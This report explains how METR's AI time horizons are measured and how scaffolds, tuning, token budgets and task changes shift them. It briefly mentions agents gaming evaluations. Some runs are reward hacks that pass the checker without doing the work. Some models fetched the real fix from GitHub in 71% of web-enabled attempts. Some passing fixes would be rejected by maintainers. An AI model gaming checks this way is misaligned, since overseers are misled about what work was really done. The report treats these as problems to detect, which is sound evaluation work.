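# Measuring the time horizons of AI systems: single models, scaffolds, agent teams and human steering

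## What is a time horizon, and what is being tested when one is measured?

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability in human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI runs; AI systems typically finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, which tests leading AI models. METR began in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

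Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it is hard to tell what work an AI could do from its score on an ordinary test. They plotted horizons against release dates and found exponential growth. One review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimates that horizons doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

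A model alone cannot attempt METR's tasks; it needs a program around it, and the score comes from the two together. People usually read METR's chart as if it measured models alone. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, the podcast AXRP's example of a typical METR statement was that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

### The program around the model

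A language model takes in text and produces text. It needs other software, called a scaffold or often a harness, to open files or run calculations. If a shop owner wants an AI to match a year of receipts against the shop's bank statements, the scaffold opens the files, passes their contents to the model, runs the calculations the model specifies, keeps a record of the work so far, and determines when to call the model again and when to stop. A model and its scaffold together make an agent.

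The scaffold might start a separate model session, called a subagent, for the March receipts. Orchestration means dividing the year's receipts among several subagents and combining their totals. Elicitation means getting the model to show what it can do. For example, someone who notices that the model keeps swapping days and months in the dates might add a line to the instructions, give it a spreadsheet tool, and try again. The token budget is the most text the system may read and write on one attempt, counted in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A year of receipts could use up a small token budget.

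The task also needs a checker to determine whether the books are right. The checker may be a test, a program, a person or another model; here it could compare the final balance with the bank's. If the owner interrupts halfway to explain that a supplier has changed its name, that is an intervention, and a correct result afterwards is an assisted success. A correct result with no intervention is an autonomous success, which is the kind METR's horizons measure.

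### From human times to a horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, of which 66 were a set of shorter ones and the rest came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST. Each task is self-contained, with a clear goal and automatic scoring.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It hires skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. In the original study, an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow worker affects less than the ordinary average. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric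 mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.) For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these workers to new hires or freelancers who start without knowing the project, and who therefore take longer than someone who already knows it.

This step introduces considerable uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that scales all the human times equally also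 scales all the horizons equally, leaving the slope of the trend unchanged.

METR then runs the AI, starting with elicitation on a small development set of tasks, where it picks a scaffold and fixes failures that seem to come from the set-up. On a separate, larger test set, it launches six independent runs per task, about a thousand in all, each with a token limit and a time limit. METR then looks for reward hacks, meaning runs in which the agent got the checker to pass without doing the work, and human reviewers settle the doubtful cases. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

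The last step is a curve. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, to the agent's results against the logarithm of human task length. In symbols:

```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

Here *t* is the human task length, *p(t)* is the predicted chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and the predicted chance of success is 50% for any *β*. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

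OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's time horizons for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve and give a *β* of about 0.81, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%.

| Human task length | Chance of success on the curve through GPT-5's two points |
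|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Because the slope is gentle, a difference between set-ups that would look minor as a test score can look much larger on a horizon chart. Suppose a better scaffold lifts GPT-5's success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes from 50% to 55%, and improves the odds by the same factor at every other length. The 50% horizon then rises from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 55 minutes, a gain of 28%.

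The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A scaffold that doubles a weak model's horizon may be a smaller improvement than one that doubles a strong model's.

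### What the score belongs to

By the time the test runs begin, METR has settled all of the following:

- the model and, for an open-source model, the provider that runs it
- the scaffold, which could be a research scaffold such as ReAct or Triframe, or a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex
- the tools the scaffold offers
- the token limit and the time limit
- whatever tuning came out of the development set

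Changing any of these makes it a different experiment, which may give a different time horizon. METR's definition refers to the task length at which an AI *agent* should succeed, and Kwa and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a scaffold. The labels on the chart give only the model's name.

The dependence is clearest for old models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and moved its tests to new software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that already had horizons, partly because models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold before they could use the tools. The new estimates for the 14 mostly fell within the old margins of error. That is mildly reassuring, but the tasks and software changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

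Golev (2026) argues in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that a model's name alone doesn't fully specify what is being compared. Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 coding tasks. For a given model, the choice of scaffold changed the pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest of these gaps was clearly distinguishable from chance. It changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. The study therefore provides strong evidence that scaffolds affect token use, but only weak evidence that they affect success. Still, an 8-point gain at the midpoint of GPT-5's curve would lengthen its time horizon by about half.

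There is still a reasonable case for the shorthand. METR tunes each set-up to remove failures that don't really reflect the model's ability. If that tuning gets close to the best the model can do, the score depends little on the choice of scaffold and is a fair estimate of a property of the model. Whether it gets that close can be tested by seeing how much better other people can make the same model perform with a different scaffold, a larger budget or a team of agents.

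### What counts as one long task

METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. An AI that can solve a one-hour mathematics problem can solve a thousand of them, but METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR treats a search through ten million words in the same way, because many people (or many parallel calls to a model) could each take a portion. The typical long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

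If each month in the shop owner's books is independent of the others, doing the books for a year is a one-month task done twelve times. Finding out why the year's total is off by forty dollars is closer to a single long task, because the cause might involve more than one month, such as a refund entered twice in different months.

The rule keeps horizons from growing just because someone bought more copies of an agent. It also excludes the work that a group of agents can divide most easily. But it excludes only work that splits "trivially", which leaves many tasks that can be divided with planning. A large program, for example, does not split into independent pieces on its own, though a good plan can divide it into parts that several workers build separately and then fit together. If orchestration lengthens horizons, it must do so on tasks like this. METR describes a run as one agent working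 in one task environment and does not mention teams of agents in that description. A scaffold that started its own subagents would presumably still count as one agent.

The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. METR gives a breakdown for GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the range around its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of those tasks, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs at a task would have had the same result on about 3% of tasks, rather than two-thirds.

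So a 50% horizon is largely a statement about which tasks an agent can do, and only partly about how reliably it does them. Running the same agent again offers hope mainly on the third where results vary. On the tasks it always fails, something about the attempt has to change: the tools, the plan, the model, or a hint from a person. (Six failures do not prove that a seventh run would fail, but they make repetition look like a poor bet.)

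### Where measurement stands

By early 2026, the original suite had too few hard tasks to measure the best agents reliably. Most of its tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Locating a 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, including many that the agent fails, and the best agents were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The resulting estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

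Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. A correction like this can therefore change a horizon as much as a scaffold that seems to add 15%.

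Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. A METR researcher argued this on LessWrong in reply to a critical post titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat*. The researcher conceded that the suite had too few long tasks and that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what it could measure. But most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model, so differences between models are generally significant even where their margins of error overlap. The argument should also apply to two scaffolds tested on the same tasks with the same model, but it does not apply when two developers report results from different suites.

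The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Two human attempts at every task would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

METR extended its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology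 Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In one of METR's two tests of judgment, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The gains are therefore clearest on work that can be scored automatically, and passing an automatic check is easier than satisfying a colleague. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined fixes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects. All the fixes had passed the automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

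Naam makes the same criticism much more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. Naam compares such figures with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI, in which AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustments) and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider may be up to ten times faster. Naam estimates the full gap between benchmark-based projections and the company data at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, which is more than this difference in speed can explain.

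## Do commercial coding tools give longer horizons than simple test scaffolds?

The LessWrong post that criticised METR for having too few long tasks also objected to its scaffolds. Many programmers run models inside commercial coding tools, chiefly Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its Claude models, and Codex, OpenAI's counterpart. The post claimed that much of the improvement programmers noticed between April and December 2025 came from these tools rather than from better models. Since METR did not use them, the argument went, its chart had understated the best available AI ever since the tools came out in May 2025. A commenter then pointed out that METR had tested both tools and found no significant difference. One of the post's writers was embarrassed to have missed this and added a correction, but still found the result really surprising. (The post also mistook Inspect for a METR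 scaffold. Inspect is open-source testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, and METR runs various scaffolds inside it.)

METR's scaffolds are not all simple, and one of them chooses actions in a more elaborate way than either commercial tool. The surprise is still understandable, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into making their tools good at software engineering.

### How the four scaffolds choose an action

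METR takes most of its measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Like Claude Code and Codex, they work through a task one action at a time. If the task is to find out why a shop owner's total for the year is off by forty dollars, an action might be running a command or editing a file.

ReAct is a single loop. The model takes an action, such as listing every refund, and the scaffold shows it the result. The model then chooses its next action based on everything so far, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer.

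Triframe goes through three steps before every action. First, an adviser subagent suggests a strategy, such as looking for entries that appear in two different months. Several actor subagents then propose actions in parallel. One might search for duplicate amounts, while another might compare the monthly totals with the bank's. Finally, several rater subagents, also in parallel, compare and rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the proposal with the highest rating, then repeats the cycle.

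Codex is similar to ReAct. It runs one loop, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files and much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

Claude Code has similarly elaborate instructions and a simple main loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search through code or plan the next steps. In the shop example, it might send a subagent through all twelve months of files to bring back only the suspicious entries. The main agent decides if and when to use subagents, whereas Triframe consults its subagents before every action.

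METR measured GPT-5 with Triframe, so at least one horizon reported under only a model's name came from a design with several agents. Triframe's agents all work on the same next step, unlike a team that divides a project among planners and workers. They also spend tokens on proposals that Triframe discards. In the November 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's scaffold used more tokens per action because OpenAI's interface could not return several replies to one request. METR therefore raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used.

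One clear advantage of the commercial tools is that each company has optimised its tool for its own models. METR has not tuned Triframe or ReAct for any one company's models. It originally wrote Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR published a comparison of commercial coding tools with its own scaffolds on its enlarged task suite. It had already measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and a METR researcher added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Each commercial tool was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model, since preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

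The researcher made two small changes to the commercial tools so that they showed the agent how many tokens it had left and retried model requests that timed out. Because of a scoring problem, one of 69 task families ran without the token messages. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million with every scaffold.

Claude Code or Codex could do poorly simply because METR had connected it badly to the test system. To check for this, the researcher read transcripts from tasks where a commercial tool had done much worse than METR's scaffold. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. This check looked for mistakes that hurt the commercial tools, so any bias it introduced would probably favour them. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and the researcher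 reviewed the runs it flagged.

The commercial tools might also need more tokens than METR's scaffolds. To check, the researcher plotted each agent's score at smaller token budgets, counting any run that had not finished within the budget as a failure. A curve that levels off suggests that extra tokens would add little. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not level off as clearly as the others, so the researcher measured its horizon again with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. In preliminary results, the horizon barely changed.

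Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. METR concluded that the commercial tools don't make a huge difference to the time horizons of these two models, and probably don't for other recent models either.

### What the percentages mean

METR's tasks are a sample of all the tasks it could have used, and another sample would have given somewhat different horizons. A bootstrap estimates how much this matters. It draws a new list of tasks at random from the real one, allowing repeats, so some tasks appear two or three times and others not at all. It then calculates both scaffolds' horizons on the new list. This is repeated thousands of times, and the percentage is the share of lists on which a given scaffold had the longer horizon.

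A share of 50.7% is almost an even split, while 14.5% means that Triframe was ahead on about 85% of the lists. The second result leans towards METR's scaffold, but it isn't significant by the usual standard, which would require Codex to win on fewer than 2.5% or more than 97.5% of the lists.

These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold beats the other, not by how much, and the differences could still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that chance in the choice of tasks typically shifts the ratio between two scaffolds' horizons by a factor of 1.3. The Opus 4.5 result would then be compatible, at the 95% level, with Claude Code lengthening the horizon by two-thirds or shortening it by 40%. For GPT-5, the best estimate would be that Triframe's horizon was about a third longer than Codex's, but Codex's could still be a quarter longer than Triframe's.

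So METR's result is decent evidence that commercial tools would not have raised the horizons on its chart several-fold, but weak evidence against a gain of a third. If horizons double every four months, one of METR's estimates of the recent trend, a gain of a third amounts to less than two months of progress.

Earlier tests add some support. METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, and later with Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement either time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main scaffold. METR did not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the size of that gap is unreliable.

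The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test bears on one weakness of the February comparison, which used the ordinary GPT-5. METR accepted that GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI trained for coding, might be much better at using the Codex tool, but doubted that the horizon would more than double. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also a model for use in Codex, and it still seems to have done worse there than in METR's scaffold. OpenAI had assured METR that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this.

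### An absent user

The transcripts suggest why the commercial tools did not outperform the simple scaffolds. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report addressed to a user, although there was none, offering, for instance, to save its changes to the project's history. METR took this as a sign that the model had not recognised that it was in an automated test, and suspected that the lack of replies put it in an unfamiliar situation.

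In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR guesses that the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list. Another task limited the number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with an automated script that did not print the results, so it got no information from them.

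A person watching could have corrected most of this with one sentence. METR's main explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, whereas its horizon tasks allow no human input. The kinds of tasks probably differ somewhat too. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes a related difference. An agent working alone has to find the relevant part of a large program, a problem it largely avoids when the user drives the work.

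Programmers could therefore be right that Claude Code made them much more productive, even if it adds little to autonomous horizons. They are describing what a person, a model and a tool do together, and the time horizon of that combination has to be measured separately.

METR also thought its versions of the commercial tools were unpolished, and that extra instructions not to give up early might improve them moderately. This is a serious reservation, because a poor connection between a scaffold and a test can lower scores a lot. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues of five scaffolds on one model. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. METR's reading of transcripts should have caught a failure that large, but it could easily have missed smaller ones.

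### Comparisons on other benchmarks

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper by Vats and Golev for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports much the same for success rates. They tested models in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others.

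The scaffolds differed much more in token use. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Vats and Golev counted about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode. The two scaffolds took similar numbers of turns, so the gap comes mainly from how many tokens each turn used, though differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may account for part of it. With both models, the scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK was more likely to submit a wrong solution, and OpenCode ran out of time more often than it submitted a wrong answer. The study bears only indirectly on METR's result because it limited every attempt to 15 minutes and included neither Claude Code nor Codex.

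Using more tokens does not reliably raise the success rate. Vats and Golev quote results for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models METR tested, on the related benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. It scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

A gap of 8 points in Vats and Golev's comparison could come from the scaffold or from luck, because the same agent also gets different results when it runs twice. Liu and Han therefore reran the same model in the same scaffold and compared the differences between scaffolds with the variation between these runs. They tested seven models, most of them newer than METR's two, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is a very simple scaffold, with a single tool for running commands and no way to shorten an overlong conversation. Comparing it with Claude Code is therefore close to METR's test of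 Claude Code against ReAct.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software projects. The agents worked offline because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks four of the models solved in each run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
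|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No scaffold was best across the models. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold again. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

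The result for Opus 5.5 is the most relevant to METR's because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. Claude Code still had no lead on the hardest tasks. On the easier ones, it scored about 2 points higher than both other scaffolds, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some real differences between scaffolds appeared, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the length limit and OpenCode did not. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. This dependence on the model fits METR's impression that ReAct suits Opus 4.5 while Triframe suits GPT-5. It also supports METR's current practice of choosing a scaffold for each model on a small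 development set, with Claude Code and Codex among the candidates.

Liu and Han's results also count against the idea that better tools drove the progress of 2025. The LessWrong post had singled out November 2025, when a major Claude Code update arrived alongside Opus 4.5. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier, which probably predates that update, and the model came within one task of its usual score on the hardest 45 tasks. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, though token use nearly doubled. Neither result quite settles the matter, since a 2026 model may need less help from its scaffold than a 2025 model did.

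These results are pass rates, and how much a gap between them changes the horizon depends on how high the rates are. Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of the easier tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. If its success fell with task length as gradually as GPT-5's does, a real gap of that size would mean a horizon more than 50% longer. The same 2-point gap around a 50% pass rate would mean a horizon only about 10% longer. The tasks were too easy to show the length at which Opus 5.5 would succeed half the time. It solved at least 80% of even the hardest 45 in every run, and nearly all of those should take a person one to four hours. Results could differ on much longer tasks, particularly for a scaffold like mini-SWE-agent, which has to stop once the conversation becomes too long for the model to read.

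Cost also depended on the pairing of model and scaffold. For Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite being the lightest scaffold, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and each step added to the history it had to resend.

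## How far do tuning, tokens and extra attempts move the number?

Switching from METR's scaffolds to Claude Code or Codex barely changed the horizons METR measured, but evaluators can get more out of a model by spending more engineering time on its scaffold, raising its token budget, or letting it try more than once. Suppose an agent is looking for the forty dollars missing from the shop owner's books. An engineer who notices that it never opens the refunds file can rewrite its instructions. A larger budget lets it read all twelve months before it runs out of tokens. If the owner can tell it that its first explanation is wrong, it can submit another. METR's HCAST tasks don't allow a second submission, so an agent that submits too early fails.

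Published comparisons often change more than one of tuning, tokens and number of attempts at once, so it is hard to tell how much the engineers' tuning alone affected the time horizon.

### Engineering time

METR spent fairly little engineering time on elicitation for its original horizon measurements. It spent the most on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, around two to three engineer-weeks each, according to an appendix in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of its 2025 paper. The other models ran in the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. METR warns in the appendix that good elicitation can make a very large difference, and it presents the horizons as a reasonable lower bound.

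OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with tools, feedback from the environment and acting as agents in general, so METR took them out of its basic scaffold and ran o1 in Triframe.

A lower bound can be looser for some models than for others. o1 had weeks of tuning and GPT-4o had almost none, so part of the gap between their horizons (39 minutes and 9 minutes) may come from the tuning. We can't tell how much without a horizon for o1 in the untuned scaffold.

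Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified using a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. They stopped each run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. If success fell with task length as gradually as it does for GPT-5, that difference would mean a time horizon more than four times as long, or over a year of progress at a seven-month doubling time.

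Engineering time does not explain all of that gap. Pimpale and colleagues note that the top scaffolds usually give the model more tools or more computation per task, and often contain knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Such prompts would be of little use on METR's varied tasks, where METR used no task-specific prompting. The size of the gap also depends on how much effort others have put into elicitation. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, they forecast 55% and 66%, and attributed the narrower gap to less elicitation effort on that benchmark.

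On SWE-bench Verified, elaborate scaffolds now seem to give the strongest models almost no advantage. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 scored only about two points higher in Claude Code than in the bare mini-SWE-agent. The choice of scaffold can matter more on other kinds of work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

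Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained more than the other Claude models from scaffolds with a separate planning step. However, the 28-point figure excludes runs broken by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which could make a scaffold's planning step more valuable than usual.

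If scaffolds favour some models over others, they could change the models' ranking as well as their measured time horizons. Starace cites some evidence that this is not a general problem. Ndzomga tested 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of agents stable.

### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

METR's January 2026 update provides a rare measurement of how changing the evaluation software affects a model's time horizon. The published estimates reflect changes to both the software and the tasks, but METR also reran five models on the old tasks after replacing its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes.

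| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not re-estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. But o3's advantage did not hold on the new tasks, where its horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The one-third fall in GPT-4o's horizon also exaggerates its loss of ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks in that range barely get harder as they get longer, so a small loss of ability shortens the horizon a lot.

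The new tasks had a larger effect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. Time-horizon estimates for the two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

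A 55% change from revising the task list is larger than most of the scaffold effects in METR's tests. An evaluator who reports that tuning added 30% to a horizon therefore needs to have measured the horizon before and after tuning on the same tasks.

### Larger token budgets

An agent can use up a token budget quickly because the scaffold usually sends the model the whole history again at every step. The model can read only so much at once, a limit called its context window. A budget of tens of millions of tokens is only useful if the scaffold can keep going once the history exceeds that limit. It can do this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary that the model writes.

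*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much large token budgets raise scores. The team ran three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) in a single ReAct-style scaffold that compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table compares the average score at the budget typical of published evaluations with the average score at the study's much larger budget. The last column roughly converts the difference into an average gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

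| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
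| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above the usual level would improve scores on the two software benchmarks only a little. That is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench, where the larger budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. TerminalBench scores were still rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores. Models also varied widely around the averages, by about 11 points either way on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath set had only twelve problems.

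Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens. The researchers split the progress between generations into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two runs, how often it solves those tasks, and how many tokens it needs. Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark analysed this way, and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used significantly fewer tokens on only four of the six. A token budget that was more than enough for an old model can therefore be too small to measure much of what its successor can do.

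The token budget has shown its largest effect on horizons in cybersecurity. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive security tasks with the help of ten professionals. With 2 million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus then reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, raising the budget to 10 million tokens, and the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

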